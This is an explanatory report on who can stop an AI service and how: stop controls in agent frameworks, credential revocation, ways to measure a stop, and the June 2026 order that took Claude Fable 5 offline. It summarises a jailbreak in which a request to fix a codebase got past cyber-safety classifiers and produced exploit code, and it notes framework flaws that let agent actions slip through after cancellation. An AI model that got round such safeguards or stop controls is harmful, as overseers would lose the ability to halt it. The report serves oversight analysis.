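# Who can switch off an AI system: developers, deployers, cloud providers and governments

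## What stopping an AI service involves, and who controls each part

An AI service consists of a trained model running on computers and the software that people and other programs use to access it. Several organisations usually share in running one. The developer trains the model and holds the original copy of its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The deployer, which may be a bank, a hospital or a government agency, uses the model in its own product or operations. The cloud provider rents out the computers. The largest cloud providers, called hyperscalers, also sell access to models that other companies trained. Governments have jurisdiction over all these organisations, but the developer and the deployer are often under different governments.

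Each of these parties can stop part of the service, but none can always stop all of it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, finds that the authority to stop AI is also divided, and that no single public or private actor has the right to stop a whole system of AI agents. This became a practical question in June 2026, when the developer Anthropic took its model Claude Fable 5 offline for every user after a US government order.

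An AI agent is harder to stop than a chatbot, which returns text to a person. An agent is software that uses a model to choose steps and carries them out with tools such as an email account, a customer database or a payment system. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, lists memory, outside data and "triggers" (the conditions on which an agent acts) among the parts of such a system, and says that some agents start sub-agents. Stopping the system means dealing with its model calls, agents and scheduled jobs, and with the actions they have set off.

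### One claim, from the policyholder to the computers

In a hypothetical case, an insurer runs 200 claims agents on a model it buys through a cloud provider. A policyholder submits a photograph of a dented car door and a $640 repair bill. The claim goes first to the insurer's orchestration software, which starts agents, gives them tools and credentials (passwords and digital keys) and passes their requests to a model. The insurer controls this layer. Its engineers choose which agents run, which accounts they can access and which model they use.

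The orchestration puts the bill, the policy and the insurer's instructions into a request and sends it through an API, the interface that lets a customer's software use a model run by someone else. The request includes a key that identifies the customer, and whoever issued the key can refuse it. Here the cloud provider issued it, because the insurer bought the model from the cloud provider's catalogue. A copy of the model then processes the request on the cloud provider's processors. The cloud provider controls these machines and the network that connects them, but the developer decides whether the model stays on sale.

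The model returns a few lines of text proposing a payment of $640, but no money has moved yet. As Perez stresses, a model's output becomes an action only when a program carries it out. Here the orchestration does so by sending an instruction to the insurer's bank. The bank, which is not one of the four parties, then holds the instruction.

Perez finds this somewhat reassuring because the program is conventional software, so revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection will stop it, whatever the model produces. But he counts at least six places to intervene: the model, the interfaces to tools, the server on which the agent's program runs, the servers on which the model runs, the processors, and the power supply. Stopping only one of them leaves something running. If the program's server shuts down, someone can start the program again elsewhere; if the model stops responding,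 the program keeps running and has already issued its tool calls. Perez says the model provider typically controls the model's servers, which fits a direct sale. In the insurer's case they belong to the cloud provider, so a request to shut them down would have to go to that company.

### What each party can do

The developer can refuse a customer's key, if it issued the key, or withdraw the model from everyone. Either way, the customer's program survives, and it may not need that model. In *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, a USA Today article, the law professor Thinh Nguyen compares the model to an actor and the surrounding software, called the harness, to the stage and script. If one model becomes unavailable, the harness can send its requests to another supplier's model, much as an understudy replaces an actor. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee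 a stop. That may be true if the harness's owner has hidden it or lost track of it. But an insurer at least knows which building to go to, and Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND says in the same article that a stop within one building could be "trivially easy", a matter of pulling a plug.

The deployer can halt its agents and revoke the credentials they use to reach records and money, but the stop commands in common agent software may not stop every action. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested whether six open-source frameworks, the toolkits deployers use to build orchestration, prevent every action under a control from taking effect once an operator has paused, cancelled or timed out a run. None of the six fully did. Five of them let a human approve an action beforehand, and in all five, another action in the same step went through while the run was waiting for the human's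 answer. Some cancelled runs completed an action after the software had reported the cancellation. Khan used tiny purpose-built workflows, so the tests show that these failures can happen but give little indication of how often. When Khan had live models do ordinary customer-service tasks, they made their changes one at a time and did not trigger the flaw.

Other frameworks have more limited stop controls. According to *Airlock* (2026), a proposal for containing faulty groups of agents, the current version of CrewAI has limits on time and number of steps but no stop or cancel command. In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, agents that have already received a message keep processing it after a cancellation.

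Removing an agent's credentials reaches further than cancelling, but it also leaves gaps. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains that an acknowledged cancellation proves that some service accepted the request, a process exit proves that one process ended, and a revoked token (a digital pass) proves that its issuer will no longer accept it. All three can be true while a job waits in a queue, a timer counts down, or a second credential that the agent obtained with the first still works. The Australian Signals Directorate warns of systems that check an agent's rights once, at start-up, and then rely on the stored answer. In such a system, a withdrawn permission may have no effect until the next restart.

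Zhu and Wang propose a "fence" at the receiving end, where the bank or database checks at the moment of action that the authority behind the request is still valid. In their small test suite, an already scheduled action went through when runs relied on cancellation alone, but was refused when the fence was added. The fence works only if the receiving service cooperates. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* reports a cruder measure in August 2026 guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which tells organisations they may have to cut the links between agents and the infrastructure running their models, as well as stopping the agents' own processes.

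A cloud provider can suspend a customer's account, which stops whatever the customer runs there. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that cloud companies could enforce rules on a regulator's behalf by denying access to rule-breakers, or by limiting their computing power during an investigation. They could also act on their own terms of service or on intelligence from the police. These measures only work on AI systems that run in the provider's data centres, as most do for now, Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* points out. Remotely shutting down a system on a customer's own machines requires a means of remote access that the user has not disabled.

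A government can rarely switch off an AI service itself, but it can order the developer, deployer or cloud provider to act, or make network operators block access to the service. Mondaq describes the legal grounds for such orders as "muddled and fragmented". *Global AI Governance*, by Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, observes that a small state usually cannot reach a foreign developer's staff or assets, but can enforce its rules against deployers at home. According to TechRadar's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, the Cabinet Office told the BBC that the British government "cannot simply turn AI off" because others could host the same model elsewhere. That is a fair objection to a national switch for all AI, but it has much less force against stopping one deployment, since the insurer's agents do not start up again because a copy of their model is running in another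 country.

### Authority, ability and knowledge

Stopping an AI service takes authority, which is the legal or contractual right to order a stop, and ability, which is the technical means to carry it out. Someone also has to know that something is wrong. Different parties often hold the authority, the ability and the knowledge. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, says that developers have privileged knowledge of their models but that a model's actual effects depend on the setting in which a deployer uses it. The insurer's staff can see who received money, while the developer sees, at most, requests that look like any other insurer's. The bank may be the first to notice that the payments are odd, but all it can do about the agents is call the insurer.

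The law sometimes widens the gap between who has the authority to stop an AI system and who is able to. The EU's AI Act calls the developer the "provider", but Hacker and colleagues explain that a deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, significantly modifies one, or turns a general-purpose model to a high-risk use such as recruitment. The company that trained the model is then no longer the legal provider of that system, though it may still be running the model. Perez argues that the duty to act can therefore pass to the firm less able to stop the system.

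Perez also tried to count how often each element is missing. Two language models from rival laboratories independently coded about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and he kept 1,213 of them. In about 80% of those, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible but did not happen, the missing element depended on the kind of harm. In cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scoring, it was mostly authority, meaning that somebody could have intervened but nobody had a clear right to. In cases involving vehicles, robots and agents, it was mostly ability. The figures are rough, because reported incidents are not a random sample and language models make coding errors. Still, they suggest that a new legal power would help with harms like fraud but do little about systems that nobody is able to stop.

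### How to measure a stop

The time a stop takes has four parts:

**time to stop = detection + decision + transmission + execution**

The time it takes to stop an AI service has four parts. Detection runs from the first harmful action until somebody notices it. Decision lasts until a person with authority orders a stop. Transmission lasts until the order reaches whoever can carry it out, which may take a phone call inside one firm or a letter from one firm's lawyers to another's. Execution lasts until the targeted work has stopped.

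Discussions of kill switches tend to focus on execution, the stage that engineers can make very short. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites a claim by the chip maker NVIDIA that its Sentry design can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of an attempt to leave its boundary. The paper also proposes recording the times of the legal act that ends an agent's authority and of the moment the agent stops operating. A firm that kept these records could measure the combined time taken by transmission and execution. Organisations can also be slow to inform each other of a problem. Perez notes that the EU's AI Act gives the provider of a high-risk system up to fifteen days to report a serious incident to the authorities, or ten if someone has died.

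Speed is of little use if the stop hits the wrong things. Completeness is how much of the target workload a stop ends, and precision is how little else it takes down. Both can be written as fractions:

- completeness = target work ended ÷ all target work
- precision = target work ended ÷ all work ended

Stopping one agent without disrupting other work depends heavily on how agents and their tasks were tracked long before the emergency. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a shutdown may interrupt unrelated work if records of an agent's tasks are incomplete, since nobody can tell which task belongs to which agent. Zhu and Wang describe a harder case, in which a worker program serves two departments under separate permissions and one of those permissions is withdrawn. Deleting the program cuts off the other department, but leaving it running keeps the withdrawn permission in effect. According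 to SC Magazine UK, the British cyber security centre recommends giving each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials, which makes it possible to shut out one agent without affecting the others.

It is difficult to prove that a stop is complete, so Zhu and Wang's protocol allows a result of stopped, not stopped or indeterminate. A service that doesn't respond is never counted as stopped. The fractions give every piece of work equal weight, so a stop that ends 99% of the workload scores well even if it fails because it missed one very large transfer.

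An account suspension is temporary and the provider can lift it, whereas termination ends the account or contract, and the customer may have to rebuild. Neither undoes what the system has already done. Closing an account does not recall the emails sent from it, and a changed customer record stays changed until someone corrects it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) calls for safe procedures to resume work after an interruption that proves unwarranted. These procedures also matter for speed, because people who know they can undo a stop have less reason to hesitate before ordering one.

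### The insurer's 200 agents, worked through

Suppose that at 9:00 one morning the insurer loads a new file of claims rules that contains an error. The agents begin to approve claims for some damage that the policies exclude. Together they pay 600 claims an hour, and 12 of those payments are now wrong.

A claims supervisor notices the problem at 11:30. The head of claims spends forty minutes making sure before she orders a halt at 12:10. The order reaches the engineer on duty at 12:20, and the agents have stopped by 12:25. The time to stop is 150 + 40 + 10 + 5 = 205 minutes, during which the agents make 41 wrong payments. Detection and decision account for 38 of these, and a switch with an execution time of zero would have prevented only one.

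The insurer's system design determines what keeps running after the halt. Suppose the agents' program runs in the insurer's cloud account, in a data centre in the insurer's country, while the cloud provider serves the model from abroad. If the model fails to answer, the orchestration automatically switches to a second supplier. A script on a server in the insurer's finance office, with its own credentials, releases large approved claims at 18:00 each day. At 12:25 the bank holds 60 unsettled payment instructions. The table shows, for each party, the result if it takes one step and nobody else acts.

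| Who acts alone | The 200 agents | 60 payments already at the bank | The 18:00 script | Second model supplier | Other customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer withdraws the model | Switch supplier and carry on | Go through | Runs | Takes over the work | All lose the model |
| Insurer halts the agents and removes their credentials | Stop | Go through, unless the bank agrees to hold them | Runs, unless someone remembers to disable it | Receives no more requests | Notice nothing |
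| Cloud provider suspends the insurer's account | Stop | Go through | Runs | Receives no more requests | Notice nothing, though the insurer's own website goes down |
| Government blocks the network route to the model's servers | Switch supplier and carry on | Go through | Runs | Takes over the work | Lose the model inside the country, keep it abroad |

If a government orders another party to stop the service instead of blocking the route itself, that party's row in the table applies, but the shutdown takes longer because the order has to reach that party first.

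The target at 12:25 is 300 pieces of work: the 200 claims open with the agents, the 60 payments at the bank, and 40 large claims waiting for the script. Nobody can yet tell the good ones from the bad, so all 300 count. The insurer's halt ends 200 of them and nothing else, so its completeness is two thirds and its precision is 100%. Suspending the account ends the same 200 but also, say, 600 unrelated jobs the insurer runs there, so precision drops to 25%. Withdrawing the model ends none of the 300, because the second supplier's model works from the same faulty rules. It also cuts off every other customer, so completeness and precision are both zero.

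That ranking depends on where the fault lies. If the model itself had been at fault, withdrawing it would have ended the bad decisions, and the automatic switch to another supplier would have solved the problem. The developer might also have noticed the fault sooner than any single deployer if it had received complaints from many deployers at once.

The insurer can do better than two thirds by making more phone calls. Someone has to disable the script before 18:00, and someone else has to ask the bank which of the 60 payments are pending, which are complete and which it can still stop. Gulf News recommends this check for this kind of workflow. The wrong payments that settled during the morning cannot be stopped, so the insurer will have to ask for the money back.

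Restarting is also risky. In LangGraph, one of the frameworks Khan tested, resuming a paused run repeated actions the agent had completed before the pause, while three of the other frameworks did not. Before the insurer resumes paused agents on software that behaves like LangGraph, it needs to compare every open claim with the bank's records, or some policyholders will receive their $640 twice.

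## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

On the evening of 12 June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from all customers after the US Commerce Department ordered it to deny foreign nationals access to them.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The model is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to defend their own systems. Fable 5, the version for the general public, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block answers that could help with a cyberattack. The June order followed the discovery of a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets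 past such safeguards.

| Date (US Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon reportedly tells senior officials about a jailbreak of Fable 5 |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials phone Anthropic and demand that it withdraw both models, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | The Commerce Department's letter arrives |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users have lost access |
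| 26 June | Commerce allows listed organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

### How long the withdrawal took

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the arrival time of the letter, and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives the 10 pm figure. By these times, the withdrawal took about four hours and forty minutes.

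An unnamed Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 pm, more than four hours before the letter, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. An unnamed source close to Anthropic gave the same account of the call in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. If they are right, this informal deadline passed at 2:30 pm with the models still online. Some later accounts, including Spencer Fane's legal commentary *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) and The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*, apply the 90 minutes to the letter instead. But Anthropic says the order took effect immediately, so the letter had no grace period.

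The shutdown took about nine hours from that phone call. Detecting the jailbreak and deciding how to respond took longer. Fable 5 had been public for two days when officials heard about the jailbreak, and NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* describes a roughly 24-hour effort involving Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Nearly five hours is slow for the engineering task of refusing requests to a model, and executives and lawyers probably spent some of that time working out what the letter required.

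Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running throughout. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud lost it too.

### How an order about foreigners shut out everyone

Lutnick's letter imposed a licence requirement. The shutdown followed from how widely the Commerce Department defined an export.

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules and keeps a list of controlled items. BIS can also write privately to a single company to say that a particular export now needs a licence. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Just Security, 2026) notes that Commerce has used these letters fairly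 regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the letters need no public consultation and bind the company at once.

Lutnick required a licence for sending the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He also threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited two powers. One lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that carry an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using such grounds to require a licence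 for every foreign person, regardless of country.

The words "wherever located" rest on the deemed-export rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, if an engineer from India is working in Ohio on a visa and her employer gives her controlled technical drawings, the law treats the drawings as exported to India, even though they never left Ohio. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons, although Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) wrongly told its readers that green-card holders were.

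Commerce applied the rule to Fable 5, a chatbot. Under its interpretation, a Canadian student in Boston who typed a question into the model received an export, as did any foreign Anthropic employee who used it at work. Anthropic did not know which of its users were foreign and risked a penalty for each mistake, so it could be certain of complying only if it served no one.

The weak point in this argument is the claim that using a model amounts to receiving it. Someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives answers but not the weights. Mayer Brown points to three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on the BIS website in June. In January the House had passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS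 already had that power.

Commerce could answer that access to a model leaks the technology, because rival developers can send it huge numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers. This practice is called distillation, and Anthropic itself has complained about Chinese laboratories doing it. The Harvard essay makes a good argument against this answer, based on how the regulations treat object code, the machine-readable form of a program. They exclude object code from the deemed-export rule, even though a determined engineer can work back from it to the source code. By the same logic, a chatbot's answers should not count as a release of the model merely because a rival could distil them.

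Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and calls the legal framework "facially plausible". The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and an answer that helps someone build a cyberattack tool might qualify. That would justify controlling some answers, but a ban on all foreign use would be justified only if Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous ones, a point the two sides disputed. The export rules apply most naturally to the weights, but Fable 5's weights stay on the servers, so a control on them would mainly have reached Anthropic's foreign staff, including, Rozenshtein observes, some of the people needed to fix the problem.

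### Could Anthropic have kept Americans online?

Blocking every user outside the United States would have been the quickest option short of a full shutdown. Anthropic already barred access from China, so it had some means of doing this. But foreign students, visa workers and tourists inside the country would have kept their access, even though the letter covered them. The block would also have cut off Americans abroad, to whom the nationality rule did not apply.

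Checking nationality would have matched the order much better. Anthropic says it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", which is believable for that Friday evening, because it would have had to inspect a passport or residence card for every user of a product it described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Business customers present a different difficulty, because a developer that receives a request through an API can see which company sent it but usually not which person. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies that a foreign employee might use the model indirectly, through an internal tool or an autonomous agent that passes requests on.

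American business accounts look like the best candidates for restored access. Anthropic could have asked US companies to certify that only citizens and permanent residents would use the model, and restored access to those that signed. But many could not have signed truthfully. Legion, a California company that makes software for lawyers, for example, employed developers in Canada who used Fable 5. Anthropic would also have had to run the service without its own foreign engineers, and could have been exposed to prosecution if a customer certified carelessly.

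The later easing of the order suggests that the main obstacle was having to sort employees by nationality. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations "and their foreign national employees", and also for Anthropic's foreign staff, according to the text in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A service for selected American organisations was therefore feasible within two weeks, but with an exemption that only the government could grant.

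Anthropic probably had no lawful way to keep Fable 5 running for Americans on 12 June. Over the following eighteen days it probably could have set one up for some business customers, at considerable cost, but it may have seen little point. On 18 June its head of international business told reporters in Seoul that he was very confident the models would return within days (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*). Reports that Fable 5 had come back around then with nationality checks were wrong, and Tech Jacks Solutions, which had repeated them, published a correction.

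The shutdown ended all foreign use of the two models, but it also took them from every American. Those who lost Mythos 5 included organisations that were using it to find and repair their own security flaws.

### The dispute over the jailbreak

Anthropic said the jailbreak consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The model found several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. In its statement on the night of the order, Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and previously known. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that if everyone had to recall models over such narrow findings, this would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

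The company later tested whether the result was unusual. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

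David Sacks, an adviser to the administration and formerly its AI czar, gave the government's side on X. He wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that made a cyber weapon operable. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks described the export control as a reluctant last resort against a company that he said had put a consumer product ahead of safety.

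In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. He gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times. Other officials, speaking anonymously, said they had singled out one company because no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos.

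That last point is the administration's best. Anthropic had held the earlier Mythos back from the public because of its hacking ability, and Fable 5 was the new Mythos with filters added. The company also said openly that somebody would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour. A government that believed Anthropic on both points had reason to treat the first bypass of the filters as urgent, even if it had not yet produced anything alarming. Anthropic's tests show that the examples in the Amazon report were ordinary, but not what a more skilful attacker would have got out of the same weakness.

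The evidence still favours Anthropic on the narrower question of whether this jailbreak justified the order. Anthropic named the models it tested, so others can repeat the comparison, while the government has published no technical case. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. BIS chief Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the model's risks, and he named CAISI as the place where Commerce does such evaluations (S&P Global, 2026).

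The dispute over whether Anthropic "refused" is partly about wording. A source close to the company told Fox Business that it never refused to fix an issue, while Sacks complained that it would neither fix the problem nor withdraw the model. Both sides say that officials asked Anthropic on Friday to withdraw the models and that it left them up until the letter came. They differ on the tone of the calls. One official said the company had claimed that Amodei was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. The company's side denied there was a retreat and said its executives were talking to the White House within 15 minutes.

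Anthropic and the government already distrusted each other before the jailbreak. Anthropic was in court over the Pentagon's decision to blacklist it, and some observers saw the order as retaliation, which Sacks denied. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a government-approved list of 111 that could use Mythos, and that one of them was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. According to the same report, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, Amazon's finding may have affected when the order was issued more than whether it was issued.

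### Amazon's part

Anthropic has confirmed that Amazon researchers wrote the report and that the directive came after the government learned of it. Accounts of what Amazon told officials, and why, rely on unnamed sources.

Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that the company first notified Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the problem on Thursday 11 June during a call with the White House about something else. Officials suggested that he raise it with Bessent. He did so that day and added that the hacking abilities of all the leading models worried him. In Axios's account, Amazon phoned officials on Thursday night to share its report, and at least five other companies, which Axios does not name, also called that evening or the next morning.

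Politico's source said that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the new model, but Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, found it unclear whether Amazon had run its tests on request or on its own initiative. Amazon said only that governments often consult it about security risks and that it keeps those conversations private. Kessler declined to confirm or deny Jassy's role. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he told the House committee. Nolan also cites a report by Semafor, based on unnamed sources, that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said that the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

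Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and sells its models through Amazon's cloud. Amazon stood to lose money from the shutdown, so simple sabotage is an unlikely explanation. It also sells cloud services to governments, which may make it hard for the company to keep quiet about a security problem in a product it hosts. None of the reports shows that Jassy wanted or expected an export ban.

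### The terms of the return

The exemption of 26 June let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of organisations at any time and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models. His letter, as quoted by 9to5Mac, included Anthropic's commitments to "proactively detect and address security risks", work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report malicious activity it found.

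Anthropic also trained a new classifier for Fable 5. By the company's own figures, it blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, and blocked requests go to the older Opus 4.8. Fable 5 now refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming as a result. Anthropic maintains that the technique never gave access to anything dangerous, so its customers face these extra refusals because of a fix that the company thinks had little security value.

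Anthropic's promises about later models matter more. If a new model "materially advance[s] the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, Anthropic will give government partners expanded early access to the model and its safeguards so they can test both before broad release. It will assign staff to help them. It will also notify officials of significant jailbreaks, let them test the fixes, show them its reports on malicious users before publication, and set aside computing power for government research.

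Anthropic's list does not give the government a right to forbid a release, but officials may not need one. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had already set up a voluntary scheme that lets developers show the government a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they stay outside the scheme. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government first, and a person familiar with the matter called the result "a de-facto licensing regime".

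OpenAI's behaviour fits that description. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June, the day of the partial exemption, an unnamed developer released its new models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in this way. OpenAI had received no public export order, but it had seen a competitor lose its best product for eighteen days, which gave it good reason to agree.

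### Could a court have acted in time?

Anthropic complied with the order, said that it disagreed, and sent its technical staff to Washington, but it did not go to court. Legion, a customer, sued on 23 June, eleven days after the shutdown, and asked a federal court in Washington to set the directive aside. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export-control statute and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", as CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and by 7 July Legion had dropped the case, according to Sawicki (2026), in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*.

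Anthropic had already sued the government over the Pentagon's blacklisting in March 2026, and it won a preliminary injunction on 26 March, less than four weeks after filing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026) reports that the judge then put her order on hold for seven days so that the government could appeal. At that pace, even a suit against the June order filed on Monday 15 June might well have brought relief only after Commerce had given way.

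A temporary restraining order can come within days, and it was the only realistic way for a court to shorten the outage much. To get one, Anthropic would have had to persuade a judge to overrule a national-security claim almost overnight, with the government's evidence still undisclosed. The Export Control Reform Act makes this harder by exempting most decisions under it from the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A challenger has to argue that Commerce violated the Constitution or went beyond its powers altogether, and the arguments about remote access make a serious case that it exceeded them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

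Anthropic also had reasons to negotiate that were unrelated to the merits. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, it was already suing the government elsewhere, and Lutnick could end the problem with a single letter, as he eventually did. Members of Congress did not get a quicker result. Four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had relied on, whether he had skipped a consultation that the statute requires, and what would persuade him to restore access, and they requested an answer by 26 June.

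No legal remedy available that night could have kept Fable 5 online. Because the penalties applied from the moment the letter arrived, Anthropic had to obey the order before contesting it. Legion withdrew its suit before any ruling, so no judge has decided whether letting a foreigner use an AI model is an export.

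## Models sold through other companies: Bedrock, Foundry, Copilot and Cursor

On 12 June Anthropic could stop answering requests on its own servers, but it had also sold Fable 5 through other companies. Amazon offered the model in Bedrock, its catalogue of AI models for business customers. Google and Microsoft offered it in their equivalent cloud catalogues, Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts software projects, had added it to its programming assistant, Copilot. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, used it in its agents. Whether Anthropic needed these companies' help to withdraw the model depended on who was running each copy.

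### Who runs the copy

A cloud provider can sell another company's model in two ways. In a hosted arrangement, the developer gives the provider a copy of the weights and the provider runs the model. In a storefront arrangement, the provider handles sign-in and billing but forwards each request to servers that the developer controls. Customers may not know which arrangement they have, because both use the same cloud account and invoice. The developer can stop answering requests on its own in a storefront arrangement, but has to ask the cloud provider to act in a hosted one.

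| | Hosted | Storefront |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the working copy of the weights | Cloud provider | Developer |
| Who issues the customer's credentials | Cloud provider | Cloud provider |
| Who can withdraw the model without help | Cloud provider | Either |
| Who can cut off one customer without help | Cloud provider | Cloud provider, and the developer if it can tell which customer sent a request |

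Amazon hosts the models it sells through Bedrock. According to Amazon's user guide, a model company delivers its software to Amazon, which copies it into accounts that the Bedrock team owns and operates. The model company has no access to those accounts, so it cannot read customers' requests there and presumably cannot shut the model down there. Google sells Claude in Vertex AI as a managed service. Customers use Google credentials to call the model at a Google address, so Google controls their access regardless of what it has agreed with Anthropic about the weights.

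Microsoft's arrangement with Anthropic seems to have changed. According to Anthropic's documentation, when Claude first came to Foundry in November 2025, the models ran on Anthropic's infrastructure and Microsoft handled access and billing. Microsoft moved Claude in Foundry from preview to general availability on 29 June 2026, and now describes the models as "hosted on Azure", its cloud (Microsoft, 2026). Customers build with Claude through an existing Azure account and use Azure's own sign-in, billing and data controls (*As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry*, Virtualization Review, 2026). The processors are therefore Microsoft's, but that doesn't establish who can switch the model off, because a developer can rent processors and run its model on them itself.

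A cloud provider can also sell the same model in more than one way. AI Radar (2026), a tracker of Amazon's cloud announcements, lists Fable 5 as available on Amazon Web Services (AWS) through both Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS, a version of Anthropic's own developer platform. A customer has to check which one it bought to know who could cut off its model.

A Bedrock customer accepts two sets of terms, Amazon's agreement for the account and Anthropic's licence for the model. Amazon can suspend the account if the customer breaks Amazon's rules. If Anthropic believes the customer is breaking the model licence, it has grounds to object, but Amazon would have to block the customer's credentials because Amazon issued them.

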